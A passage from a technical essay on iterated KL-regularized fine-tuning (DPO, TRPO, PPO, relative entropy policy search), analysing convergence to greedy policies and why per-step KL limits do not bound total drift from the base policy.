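When Δ is tiny, the expected reward can get close to its maximum long before the model settles on the best response. Suppose there are 1,001 responses with equal base probability and rewards of 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, again with β = 1. After 100 exact steps, the expected reward is within 0.01 of the maximum, but the model gives the best response less than 10 percent of the time. That response needs about 693 steps to reach 50 percent. The estimate above would give 6,900 steps, because it treats every other response as nearly tied with the best. At 100 steps, the reward-gap bound is useless because its upper limit on the combined probability of the other responses is 905, far above 1.

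Shu and colleagues define a near-optimal set for such cases, containing every response whose reward is within some tolerance γ of the best. Let p_γ be its base probability. The policy π_T maximizes E_π[r] − (β/T) KL(π‖π_0), so it must score at least as well as the base policy conditioned on the near-optimal set. That policy earns at least J* − γ, and its divergence from π_0 is log(1/p_γ). Hence

J* − J(π_T) ≤ γ + β log(1/p_γ) / T

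Setting γ = 0 gives the first bound with a shorter derivation. When γ > 0, the bound also applies to the steering-angle example with a smooth reward, where p_0 is zero but p_γ is nonzero.

In the example with 1,001 responses, after 100 steps the model has a 99 percent chance of giving a response whose reward is within 0.05 of the best, and its answers are still spread over dozens of such responses. Continuing to 1,000 steps or more would gain less than 0.01 in reward and remove most of that variety. If the scores come from a reward model, a difference of 0.001 is probably noise, but the exact chain treats it like any other difference. Once T is well above β/Δ, that noise determines which response the chain converges to.

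### Does iterated DPO stop at the exp(r) policy?

An appendix to *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* gives a proof of the claim, mentioned earlier, that iterated DPO keeps approaching the exp(r) policy. The proof shares the assumptions used here: Bradley–Terry preferences, a fixed reward, exact steps and a reset after every round. It takes q ∝ exp(r) as the optimum and concludes that KL(q‖π_k) falls in every round that changes the policy.

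The policy q matters because, under the Bradley–Terry model, it reproduces annotators' preferences in proportion. The ratio of the probabilities it gives two responses equals the odds that an annotator prefers the first to the second. But q does not maximize expected reward, because it sometimes gives worse responses.

The first half of the proof is correct. Substituting the update into the divergence gives

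KL(q‖π_{k+1}) = KL(q‖π_k) − E_q[r]/β + log E_{π_k}[exp(r/β)]

The divergence therefore falls only while

E_q[r] > β log E_{π_k}[exp(r/β)]

The right-hand side lies between the expected rewards of π_k and π_{k+1}, and it increases toward J* as k grows. The left-hand side is fixed, and it is below J* unless all responses earn the same reward. If it is below J*, the inequality eventually fails and never holds again. The proof does not show this failure because it later assumes that q maximizes expected reward, which would make E_q[r] at least as large as the expected reward of every policy in the chain.

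In the three-response example with β = 1, q gives the poor answer 19 percent of the time, the fair answer 31 percent and the good answer 51 percent, for an expected reward of 0.66.

| Steps k | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖π_k), in nats | 2.07 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.93 | 4.27 |
| Expected reward of π_k | 0.055 | 0.268 | 0.584 | 0.732 | 0.968 | 0.9998 |

The claim looks right for the first five rounds, so an experiment of three or four rounds would seem to confirm it. In the sixth round the chain passes q and then moves away from it, with the divergence eventually growing by about a third of a nat per round. The divergence grows without limit because q still puts probability on poor answers, while the chain's probability of giving them shrinks toward zero.

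The argument works if π_∞ replaces q. That policy does maximize expected reward, and the corrected inequality is the one that gave the 1/T bound.

The paper's other contraction result, for SPIN, also holds. SPIN trains a model to tell a fixed set of expert responses from the responses it wrote in the previous round. With q now standing for the expert's policy, each exact round gives

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(1−1/β) q^(1/β)

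For β ≥ 1, each SPIN step multiplies KL(q‖π_k) by at most 1 − 1/β, so β = 2 at least halves it. SPIN's implicit reward, log(q/π_k), goes to zero as the model approaches the expert, whereas in iterated DPO the preferences between two given responses stay the same however often the model has trained on them. Benchmark scores leveled off after the third round of the paper's six-round experiment, but that experiment used the paper's own imitation method, so it doesn't test the claim about iterated DPO.

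*TPMM-DPO* (2026) attributes over-optimization across many rounds partly to noisy preferences, which bias one round's model and, through it, the next round's reference. Such noise can worsen over-optimization, but the exact chain sharpens past q even with perfect labels.

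## When each step has a hard KL limit instead of a penalty

With a hard limit, each step maximizes E_π[r] over policies with KL(π‖π_t) ≤ ε. The solution is still π_t times an exponential of the reward, so the policy moves along the same path as with a penalty. But the limit determines the length of each step, and the chain can reach a greedy policy exactly, which a penalized chain generally can't.

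### The limit sets the coefficient

In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) capped the KL divergence of the new behavior from the observed behavior at each reinforcement learning step. They worried that a policy that jumps to the best action seen so far discards most of what the earlier data covered.

To solve the problem, attach a price β to each nat of divergence:

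E_π[r] − β ( KL(π‖π_t) − ε )

For any given β this is the penalized objective plus a constant, βε. Its maximizer is therefore the KL-proximal step, and its maximum is

g(β) = βε + β log Σ π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is the dual function g. Its value is never below the best reward available within the limit, and its minimum equals that reward. The slope of g is ε minus the step's KL divergence from π_t, so if the minimum lies at a positive β, the divergence equals ε. Peters and colleagues find β at every update by minimizing g numerically. Their method also handles tasks with many states, where the reward in the exponent is replaced by a quantity that includes the estimated value of the next state.

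A hard-limited chain is a penalized chain whose coefficient β_t changes from step to step, so the rule for unequal coefficients applies. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change a hard-limited step, because β_t scales with them.

In the three-response example with ε = 0.5, the chain runs as follows:

| Step | β_t implied by the limit | Poor | Fair | Good | log(1/p_t) after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
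| Start | – | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.557 | 0.283 | 0.160 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.159 | 0.282 | 0.559 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.0004 | 0.018 | 0.981 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three steps give the same policy as one step from π_0 with β = 0.081. In the fourth step the coefficient is zero, and the policy is greedy.

Developers can also imitate a hard limit by adjusting the penalty after each update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule that halves the penalty coefficient β if the update's KL divergence was well below a target and doubles it if the divergence was well above.

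### Arrival in finitely many steps

As β falls toward zero, the KL-proximal step moves toward the greedy policy, which is π_t conditioned on the optimal responses. Its KL divergence from π_t is log(1/p_t), where p_t is again the probability that π_t gives to those responses. The limit binds while ε < log(1/p_t), because the greedy policy is then outside the trust region. Once log(1/p_t) ≤ ε, the next step moves all the way to the greedy policy, since it is now inside the region and no other policy there has higher expected reward.

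The chain always gets that far if π_0 gives the optimal set any probability. The identity behind the 1/T bound showed that a step raises log p_t by at least its own KL divergence. A step that uses its full budget therefore raises log p_t by at least ε, and the number of steps needed to reach a greedy policy is at most

log(1/p_0) / ε, rounded up.

In the example, the bound is ten steps and the chain takes four. The bound is often far too high. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the reward is pass/fail, a limit of 0.1 nats per step gives a bound of 70 steps. The exact chain takes seven, with success rates of about 4, 15, 33, 54, 76, 93 and finally 100 percent.

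The same one-step problem appears in robust optimization, where a planner seeks the worst expected cost under any distribution close to a best guess. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat a multiplier of zero as a separate case. They also prove that if the cost has a heavy right tail under the best guess, the worst expected cost is infinite however small the limit. In our setting, a reward with a heavy enough right tail under π_t would allow unlimited expected reward within any KL limit. The results here assume bounded rewards.

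A hard KL limit changes two things once the chain reaches a reward-maximizing policy. The first is how ties are resolved. The last step usually doesn't need the whole KL budget, so any greedy policy within the budget is an equally good solution. In the earlier example, the penalized chain ends with 75 percent short proofs and 25 percent long ones. With 0.3 nats left, an even split uses 0.14 nats and always giving the short proof uses 0.29, so an optimizer could return either. It keeps the 75–25 split only if it computes the step as the limit of the penalized solution as β goes to zero.

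The second is that the chain can't leave the response it arrives at. If the reward estimate in the last step favored the wrong response, later steps can't raise the others from zero probability, whereas the penalized chain can still recover. Peters and colleagues saw their method settle too early in a simulation of robot table tennis, where it learned to select among prepared strokes. From a starting success rate of about 24 percent, it could quickly converge to about 39 percent, while better starting policies reached up to 59 percent. They describe this as sensitivity to the starting policy and don't trace the cause. A neural network with the usual softmax output can't produce an exact zero, but it can make a response so rare that sampling never finds it again.

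### TRPO measures the divergence the other way

Because TRPO limits KL(π_t‖π), dropping any response that π_t can produce makes the divergence infinite. Unless π_t is already greedy, then, no greedy policy lies inside the trust region. For a single prompt the exact solution also has a different form:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · β / (ν − r(y))

Here β is again the multiplier for the limit, and ν is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. The best responses gain the most, and tied responses keep their proportions, but the factor is no longer exponential in the reward, so we can't combine steps by adding exponents.

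In the coin example with ε = 0.1, the probability of the better response after each step is:

| Limit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_t) ≤ 0.1 | 0.720 | 0.902 | 0.9994 | 1 |
| KL(π_t‖π) ≤ 0.1 | 0.713 | 0.880 | 0.975 | 0.9998 |

The second chain approaches the greedy policy but never reaches it. The difference is soon negligible, because after the fifth step the probability of the worse response is below 10^−250. Making that response even rarer adds little to TRPO's divergence, since the old policy already rarely gives it.

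For small steps, the direction of the KL divergence hardly matters as long as both responses are common. Hsu and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to show that the two penalties have nearly the same gradient when probability ratios stay close to 1. On common benchmark tasks, they found that the correlation between the two divergences was close to 1 throughout training.

The two KL directions also treat responses that π_t never gives differently. TRPO's limit has no separate term for such a response, so exact TRPO can give it positive probability. The new policy could multiply the probabilities of all other responses by exp(−ε) and move the freed probability, about 1 percent when ε = 0.01, to that response. However, an algorithm that learns only from samples has no data showing that an unseen response should get this probability.

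TRPO's limit also applies to an average over the states that the old policy visits. A rarely visited state contributes little to this average, so the policy can change a lot there. The theory requires a limit in every state, which Schulman and colleagues considered impractical because it creates so many constraints. They could test that version only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly. Their experiments on simulated robots used a limit of 0.01 nats.

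### What the improvement guarantee covers

The TRPO paper proves a lower bound on the return of a new policy, meaning the total reward it collects over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Let L(π) be the estimated return of π if the states keep the frequencies they had under π_t. Then

return of π ≥ L(π) − C · (largest KL(π_t‖π) in any state), with C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)²

where A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value. An action's advantage is how much better it is, in the long run, than the policy's average behavior in the same state. When π equals π_t, both sides equal the current return. A policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore can't do worse than π_t, and repeating the step gives a sequence of policies whose return never falls.

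This guarantee assumes exact advantages and the penalized update with coefficient C. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, which makes the steps so small that the practical algorithm uses a hard limit instead. With a limit of 0.01 nats in every state, the bound would allow the return to fall by as much as 396, even though no policy change can move the return by more than 100 with these advantages. The case for the practical algorithm therefore rests on experiments rather than on the theorem.

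Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't limit how far later policies can move from π_0. The starting policy only sets a lower bound on their return. If the rewards come from a faulty reward model, the guarantee applies to that model's score, so the true reward can fall even while the guarantee holds at every step.

### Does TRPO reach the optimal policy?

A return that never falls could still level off below the maximum. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, gave a stronger result. They showed that an idealized TRPO update has the closed form

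π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp( A_t(s, a)/β )

where A_t is the advantage under π_t. For a single prompt the advantage is r minus a constant, so this is the familiar KL-proximal step. With many states the advantages change as the policy improves, and the exponents no longer add up to T copies of one reward. Neu and colleagues point out that the update coincides with an earlier algorithm, MDP-E, whose known regret guarantee (a limit on its accumulated shortfall against the best fixed policy) implies convergence to the optimal policy of the unregularized problem.

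They also compared methods on a small grid world with a modest reward nearby and a larger one far away. Methods that moved the reference sometimes found the distant reward when the step size was moderate. With very large steps, they converged early to the nearby one. A method with a fixed uniform reference and a fixed coefficient never found the optimal policy.

However, the theorem assumes a penalty on KL(π‖π_t), whereas TRPO puts a hard limit on KL(π_t‖π). Neu and colleagues say that the version Schulman's team implemented differs only in the learning rate. That is right for relative entropy policy search, where the exact limited step is a KL-proximal step with its own β_t, but it is too strong for TRPO, because the reversed divergence gives a different update. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) notes the same mismatch in direction.

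Lazić and colleagues analyze how a hard limit affects learning from noisy rewards, using a choice between two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ. In each phase, the learner tries the actions 20 times in total, estimates the difference, and updates the policy. The penalized update sums all the estimates in the exponent, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The limited update moves the policy as far as the limit allows toward whichever action currently looks better, however small the estimated difference.

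A single wrong estimate then does lasting damage to the average. Even if the policy always picks the better action, one wrong estimate lowers that action's probability to exp(−ε), which is 0.90 for a limit of ε = 0.1 and 0.37 for ε = 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a wrong estimate is at least about 1 percent per phase for Δ = 1 and 13 percent for Δ = 0.5. This chance doesn't shrink during training, so the total loss grows in proportion to training length. In the paper's example runs of 100 phases, the penalized update converged for every setting, while TRPO found the better action quickly but kept slipping back.

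Lazić and colleagues prove this for exact steps with a fixed KL limit. Larger batches make wrong estimates less common, and a limit that shrinks over time would make each one less harmful. Lazić and colleagues suggest that TRPO works well in practice partly because its advantage estimates are good, and perhaps also because researchers keep the best policy from a run rather than the last.

### PPO's clipping

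PPO replaces the divergence with the ratio π(a|s)/π_t(a|s) for each sampled action. If the action has a positive advantage, raising the ratio above a ceiling, commonly 1.2, no longer increases the objective. If the advantage is negative, lowering the ratio below 0.8 no longer increases it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared this clipping with KL penalties on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39.

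After each iteration, PPO makes the new policy the reference for the next one, so all the probability ratios return to 1. Even if every ratio stayed at or below 1.2 within each iteration, 25 iterations could multiply an action's probability by about 95 (1.2^25).

Actual ratios often exceed the clipping limit. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) observed ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks with the limit at 1.2. Clipping removes a sample's own gradient, but the network shares its weights across samples, so gradients from other samples can keep pushing the ratio outward. In a count over a million samples, the condition for this held 25 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the task. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) adds that a clipped sample supplies no gradient to pull the policy back, which is why PPO implementations often also need early stopping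 or an adaptive learning rate.

Wang and colleagues prove that KL(π_t‖π) can be infinite even when the sampled action's ratio is within range. With three or more actions, the new policy can keep the sampled action's probability unchanged while reducing another action's probability to zero. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same concern about unsampled actions in current training. Wang and colleagues' remedy pushes the policy back toward π_t when the KL divergence itself exceeds a threshold, which keeps each update small more reliably.

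## Why limits on single steps do not limit total drift

After 100 updates that each move the policy by at most 0.01 nats of KL divergence, the final policy can be 100 nats or far more from the base policy. If KL divergence were a distance, the total could not exceed the sum of the steps, which is at most 1 nat. In a chain of exact KL-proximal steps, from the second step on, the total exceeds the sum of the steps taken so far.

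### Two small steps and a large total

For any distance d, the triangle inequality holds:

d(π_0, π_2) ≤ d(π_0, π_1) + d(π_1, π_2)

The matching statement for KL divergence would be

KL(π_2‖π_0) ≤ KL(π_2‖π_1) + KL(π_1‖π_0)

The coin example shows that total divergence can exceed the sum of the divergences of the individual steps. With β = 1, the divergence is 0.111 nats for the first step and 0.067 for the second. These add up to 0.178 nats, but the second policy's divergence from the fair coin is 0.328.

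A factor of about two would be easy to allow for. Unfortunately no fixed factor is large enough. Suppose a response has probability e^−1000 under the base policy, as one particular 1,000-token text might. Two updates then raise its probability as follows:

| Policy | Probability of the response | KL from the previous policy | KL from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_0 | e^−1000 | – | – |
| π_1 | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
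| π_2 | 0.00145 | 0.006 | 1.44 |

The total divergence is about 90 times the sum of the two steps' divergences. Nearly all of each divergence comes from the one response, which contributes its new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old. In the first step, the logarithm is about 988, but the new probability is only 0.00001. The reset makes that the starting point for the second step, so although the probability rises by a factor of 145, the logarithm is only about 5. The total is measured from π_0, so it multiplies the higher probability by a logarithm about as large as the first step's.

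This can happen without an adversary picking the policies. If this response were the only one that earned a reward, a hard-limited chain with ε = 0.01 would drift further, reaching a total of about 2.2 nats after two steps and nearly 12 after three.

The same construction works for any limit ε below 1. Give the response a probability of e^−M under π_0, ε/M under π_1 and ε/log M under π_2. For large M,

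KL(π_1‖π_0) < (ε/M) log( (ε/M) / e^−M ) = ε + (ε/M) log(ε/M) < ε

KL(π_2‖π_1) < (ε/log M) log( M/log M ) < ε

KL(π_2‖π_0) > εM/log M − log 2

The first two lines leave out the contribution of all other responses, which is negative because their combined probability falls. Both steps stay under ε for every large M, but the total grows without limit as M increases. The table above shows the case ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000. For M = 1,000,000, the total is about 724 nats.

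Bhattacharya, Kar and Pal (2009) proved a closely related result in *On Low Distortion Embeddings of Statistical Distance Measures into Low Dimensional Spaces*, which studies whether database software could treat KL divergence as approximately a distance. They construct three distributions for which the direct divergence from first to last exceeds the sum of the divergences over the two steps by a factor that grows as log(1/m)/log log(1/m), where m is the smallest probability involved. This matches the M/log M rate here. The divergence over one of their steps also grows slowly, so the example rules out a constant factor but does not show that both steps can stay small.

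Their result also points to the cause, which is very small probabilities. If no response ever has a probability below m, the KL divergence is at least half the squared straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities and at most that squared distance divided by m. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality, so

KL(π_2‖π_0) ≤ (2/m) (√ε_1 + √ε_2)²

for steps of ε_1 and ε_2 nats. *Convergence of Score-Based Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) proves an inequality of the same kind for lists of numbers that all lie between 1/C and C. For a coin that never gets more lopsided than 90 to 10, the bound is loose but usable. For a language model, where m is the probability of the least likely complete response, 2/m is astronomically large and the bound says nothing.

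### The exact excess

The amount by which the total differs from the sum has a formula. For any three distributions,

KL(p‖r) = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖r) + Σ ( p(y) − q(y) ) log( q(y)/r(y) )

Splitting log(p/r) into log(p/q) + log(q/r) and averaging under p confirms the identity. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (Adlam, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) states it for a family of measures that includes both KL divergence and squared distance, and notes that the last term can have either sign.

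KL divergence behaves much more like a squared distance than like a distance, and squared distance is easier to picture. Someone who walks one meter and then another ends at a squared distance of 4 from the start if the second meter continues straight, 2 if it turns at a right angle, and 0 if it leads back. The two steps contribute 1 each in every case, and the last term contributes 2, 0, and −2 respectively.

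In a chain with a fixed reward, every step heads in the same direction. Put p = π_{t+1}, q = π_t and r = π_0. The closed form for π_t gives log(π_t/π_0) = t·r(y)/β plus a constant, and the constant drops out because the differences between two policies' probabilities sum to zero. What remains is

KL(π_{t+1}‖π_0) = KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + KL(π_t‖π_0) + (t/β) [ J(π_{t+1}) − J(π_t) ]

Expected reward never falls in an exact chain, so the last term is never negative. After the first step, every gain in reward pushes total drift above the sum of the steps. The weight t/β also rises with each step, so a gain of 0.1 in expected reward adds 0.1/β to the excess at the second step and 1/β at the eleventh.

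The three-response example, again with β = 1, gives these figures in nats:

| Steps T | KL of the latest step | Sum of all steps | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.115 | 0.395 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.276 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.397 | 3.18 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.455 | 4.22 |
| 20 | below 0.001 | 0.470 | 4.60 |

No step moves the policy more than 0.084 nats from the previous one, but after ten steps the total drift is more than nine times the sum of the individual steps. The fifth step alone raises total drift by 0.755 nats. Of that, 0.084 is the step's own divergence from the previous policy, and the other 0.671 is four times the 0.168 that the step adds to expected reward.

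Smaller steps make the discrepancy worse. The gain in reward from one step equals β times the sum of the step's two KL divergences, one in each direction, so the steps of a whole run can add up to at most

Σ KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) ≤ ( J(π_T) − J(π_0) ) / β

and to about half of that when the steps are small. Now take β = 10 and 100 steps instead of β = 1 and ten. The final policy is the same and total drift is still 4.22 nats, but no single step exceeds 0.001 nats and all 100 of them add up to about 0.046. By making the steps smaller still, a developer could bring the sum as close to zero as desired without moving the final policy at all. The sum of the steps is therefore useless as an estimate of drift, and it looks most reassuring when training is most cautious.

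The excess drift is necessary to reach this level of reward. Since π_T maximizes E_π[r] − (β/T) KL(π‖π_0), any policy with at least the same expected reward has at least the same KL divergence from π_0. In the example, no method, with or without resets, can get an expected reward of 0.968 with a divergence below 4.22 nats. A fixed penalty with β = 1 keeps the policy closer to π_0 only by accepting a lower expected reward.

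The hard-limited chain from the previous section shows the same gap. With ε = 0.5, it reaches the greedy policy in four steps that total about 1.52 nats, but it ends 4.61 nats from the base policy. The formula is the same except that the sum of 1/β over the earlier steps replaces t/β.

### Growth with the square of the number of steps

How fast does drift build up? Write a = T/β again and let it vary smoothly. The divergence from the base policy is

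KL(π_a‖π_0) = a J(π_a) − log Σ π_0(y) exp( a r(y) )

The derivative of the logarithm is J(π_a), and J itself rises at the rate Var(r), the variance of the reward under the current policy. Two terms cancel, which leaves

d KL(π_a‖π_0)/da = a Var(r)

The factor a means that drift speeds up as training goes on, even if the variance stays the same. With constant variance, total drift is a² Var(r)/2, or T² Var(r)/(2β²). A single step costs Var(r)/(2β²), so T steps of ε nats each produce a total of

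T² ε

although they add up to only Tε.

The variance stays exactly constant if the reward has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) under π_0, because multiplying a Gaussian by an exponential of the reward shifts it toward higher rewards without changing its width. Each step of 0.01 nats raises the average reward by 0.14 standard deviations, so after 100 steps it is 14 standard deviations above where it started. Total drift is then 100 nats, although the drifts of the single steps add up to only 1 nat. After the first ten steps, total drift is 1 nat, so a linear extrapolation from there would give 10 nats at the end, a tenth of the actual total.

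With rewards confined to a range R, the variance can't exceed R²/4, so an exact chain always satisfies

KL(π_T‖π_0) ≤ T² R² / (8β²)

This bound does limit total drift, but it grows with T² and depends on the penalty coefficient and the rewards. A cap on the KL divergence of each step does not imply this bound.

Several authors have looked for a replacement for the triangle inequality that holds for all Gaussians, whatever their means and widths. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, showed that two small steps of ε_1 and ε_2 nats give a total of at most about 3ε_1 + 3ε_2 + 2√(ε_1ε_2). Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, found the smallest bound that holds in every case. To leading order for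 small steps it is

ε_1 + ε_2 + 2√(ε_1ε_2) = (√ε_1 + √ε_2)²

For two equal steps, the new bound is 4ε, half the earlier 8ε. Neither bound depends on the number of dimensions. Xiao and colleagues note that a method for safe reinforcement learning had used the earlier bound to extend a guarantee from one policy update to several, and that the new bound strengthens this guarantee.

In this formula, square roots of KL add, as lengths do. *Stress-Aware Learning under KL Drift via Trust-Decayed Mirror Descent* (Nixon, 2025) similarly measures change in an environment by a path length, the sum of √(KL/2) over the rounds. For Gaussians of fixed width, this path length is proportional to the ordinary distance the mean travels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also assumes that √KL adds across rounds of human feedback, because KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps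 in its training runs.

However, the T²ε rule holds only to leading order, so it can underestimate total drift when the steps are large or the chain is long. Two steps of 0.01 nats can produce a total drift of at most 0.0428 nats, close to the predicted 0.04, but two steps of 1 nat can produce 8.14 instead of 4. Xiao and colleagues show that the worst case occurs when the mean stays fixed and each step widens the distribution along the same axis. A step of 0.01 nats can multiply the variance by about 1.21, and these factors compound. Ten such steps give a total of about 2 nats, where T²ε gives 1. A hundred multiply the variance by roughly 250 million, and the total exceeds 100 million nats. A hard-limited chain would take exactly these steps if actions were Gaussian and the reward were the squared distance from the mean. T²ε therefore describes the drift when the reward's variance is steady,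 but it is not an upper bound, even for Gaussians.

In the three-response example, total drift also exceeds the square rule's prediction for a while, because the variance of the reward rises during the first few steps. The first step adds 0.021 nats, so the rule predicts about 0.54 nats after five steps, but the actual drift is 1.67 nats.

Drift is much slower when the steps are unrelated. Suppose a response has 100 independent parts and each update changes a different part. The last term of the three-point identity is then zero at every step, so the divergences add, and 100 steps of 0.01 nats total 1 nat. Steps in random directions produce roughly the same total on average, because a new step is as likely to reverse earlier changes as to extend them.

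Real updates mix consistent and unrelated movements, because noisy reward estimates push the policy in different directions from batch to batch. I still would not count on noise to keep drift low. If half of each step's 0.01 nats comes from a consistent shift of a Gaussian's mean and half from movement in unrelated directions, the consistent half contributes 50 nats after 100 steps and the rest contributes 0.5.

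### Where drift stops

For a single prompt with a best response that π_0 can produce, growth of this kind can't last. The policy π_T scores at least as well as the greedy policy π_∞ on the objective E_π[r] − (β/T) KL(π‖π_0), and its expected reward is no higher, so its divergence can't be larger either:

KL(π_T‖π_0) ≤ KL(π_∞‖π_0) = log(1/p_0)

In the example, total drift cannot exceed 4.61 nats, and it has reached 92 percent of that limit by the tenth step. After that, the variance of the reward is close to zero and total drift barely changes. In the Gaussian calculation, drift never levels off because a Gaussian reward has no maximum.

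This ceiling depends only on how likely the base policy was to give a best response, not on the step size. If the base policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the reward is pass/fail, drift on that prompt stops at 6.9 nats. With a limit of 0.1 nats per step, the exact chain gets there in seven steps, even though the individual step sizes add up to at most 0.7 nats. But if a learned reward model gives its highest score to a single long text with a base probability of e^−1000, drift can continue to 1,000 nats. Because automatic checkers accept many responses, they tend to put a much lower ceiling on drift than learned reward models do.

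The ceiling applies only to KL(π_T‖π_0), where the trained policy comes first. KL(π_0‖π_T) is 4.9 nats after ten steps of the example and 14.3 after twenty, and it keeps growing by nearly 1 nat per step as the trained policy makes poor answers rarer. TRPO uses this second direction, so an engineer who monitors drift the same way will see it rise long after the model's behavior has settled.

### Distances that do add up

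One response to all this is to limit each step with a measure that obeys a triangle inequality, so that the individual limits add up to a limit on the total. Total variation is the simplest candidate. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities, and it equals the largest difference in probability that the two give to any set of responses. It runs from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality connects it to KL divergence:

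total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

A step of 0.01 nats thus moves the policy by at most 0.071 in total variation, and T steps of ε nats move it by at most T√(ε/2). For steps of 0.01 nats, this bound exceeds 1 after 15 steps and no longer limits the drift, since total variation is never more than 1. To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.1 after 100 steps, each step would have to be limited to 0.000002 nats, 5,000 times less than 0.01.

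*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) applies this kind of accounting to two steps at a time. Its data come from an older policy μ, and it limits the product of two total variation distances, one from μ to the new policy and one from the current policy to the new one. With the triangle inequality and Pinsker's inequality, the condition becomes

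KL(π‖π′) + √( KL(μ‖π) KL(π‖π′) ) ≤ δ

where π is the current policy and π′ the new one. If δ = 0.01 and the current policy has not moved from μ, the next step may use the full 0.01 nats. If it has already moved by 0.01, the next step may use only 0.0038, and if it has moved by 0.1, only 0.0008. A rule that counts earlier movement has to shrink later steps, which is what a reference reset avoids.

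Total variation also differs greatly from KL for the rare response in the first table. KL(π_2‖π_0) is 1.44 nats, but the total variation between the two policies is only 0.00145, because they behave alike in all but about 1 in 700 responses. For most purposes, total variation describes the change better. If the rare response is dangerous, though, the increase in its probability from e^−1000 to 0.00145 is what matters, and total variation barely reflects it. After ten steps of the three-response chain, both measures are large, with a total variation of 0.93.

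Limiting total variation in a language model takes some work because the policy chooses each token from a large vocabulary. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that PPO's probability ratio for a sampled token is a noisy one-sample estimate of the total variation between the old and new token distributions. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, though less than 1 percent of the probability has moved. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO can leave the update unclipped, though 19 percent of the probability has moved. Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary at every position would take a lot of memory, so their method, DPPO, uses approximations that need less. One is based on the change in the sampled token's own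 probability, and another on the K most likely tokens.

*TROLL* (2025) enforces an exact KL limit at each token by projecting the new distribution back into the trust region, and uses a sparse version of the distribution to keep the computation manageable. Both methods enforce the limit on each step more accurately, but neither limits how far the latest policy can move from π_0. Their limits also apply to individual tokens, and the divergence between complete responses is the sum of the token divergences. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows up to 10 nats in one step for a 1,000-token response.

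Fisher–Rao distance is the natural length behind the square-root rule. For small steps, KL divergence is half its square, which is why the square roots of KL add along a straight path. Between two policies it equals

2 arccos( Σ √( p(y) q(y) ) )

and its maximum is π (here the number 3.14…). A step of 0.01 nats typically has a length of about 0.14 and can't exceed 0.2, so the guaranteed bound reaches the maximum after 16 steps, hardly later than for total variation. In the three-response example, the ten steps have lengths that add up to about 2.9, while the direct distance from start to finish is 2.7. The chain moves along a nearly straight path, and step lengths account for almost all of the distance. Yet the distance doesn't limit KL divergence. Between π_0 and π_2 in the first table it is a mere 0.08.

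The Fisher information matrix is the usual tool for working with this geometry. It describes how the policy responds to small changes in the network's weights, and TRPO uses it to approximate the KL divergence of a step. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) considers the matrix too computationally demanding for large models and instead penalizes the variance of the probability ratio, which needs only sampled tokens. This variance also approximates the KL divergence, but only for small steps, so it can't measure the distance between policies that are already far apart.

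### Stricter limits on each step

Total variation and Fisher–Rao distance add up across steps, but bounding them does little to bound the KL divergence from π_0. For that, each step must also limit changes in the probabilities of the rare responses that caused the problem. The crudest way is to cap the change in every response's log-probability. These changes add, so if no log-probability moves by more than c in a step, none moves by more than Tc in T steps, and the total drift is at most Tc nats. With c = 0.14, each step has a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats, and 100 steps drift by at most 14 nats. The Gaussian chain with the same KL per step drifts by 100 nats over 100 steps, because its log-ratios are unbounded.

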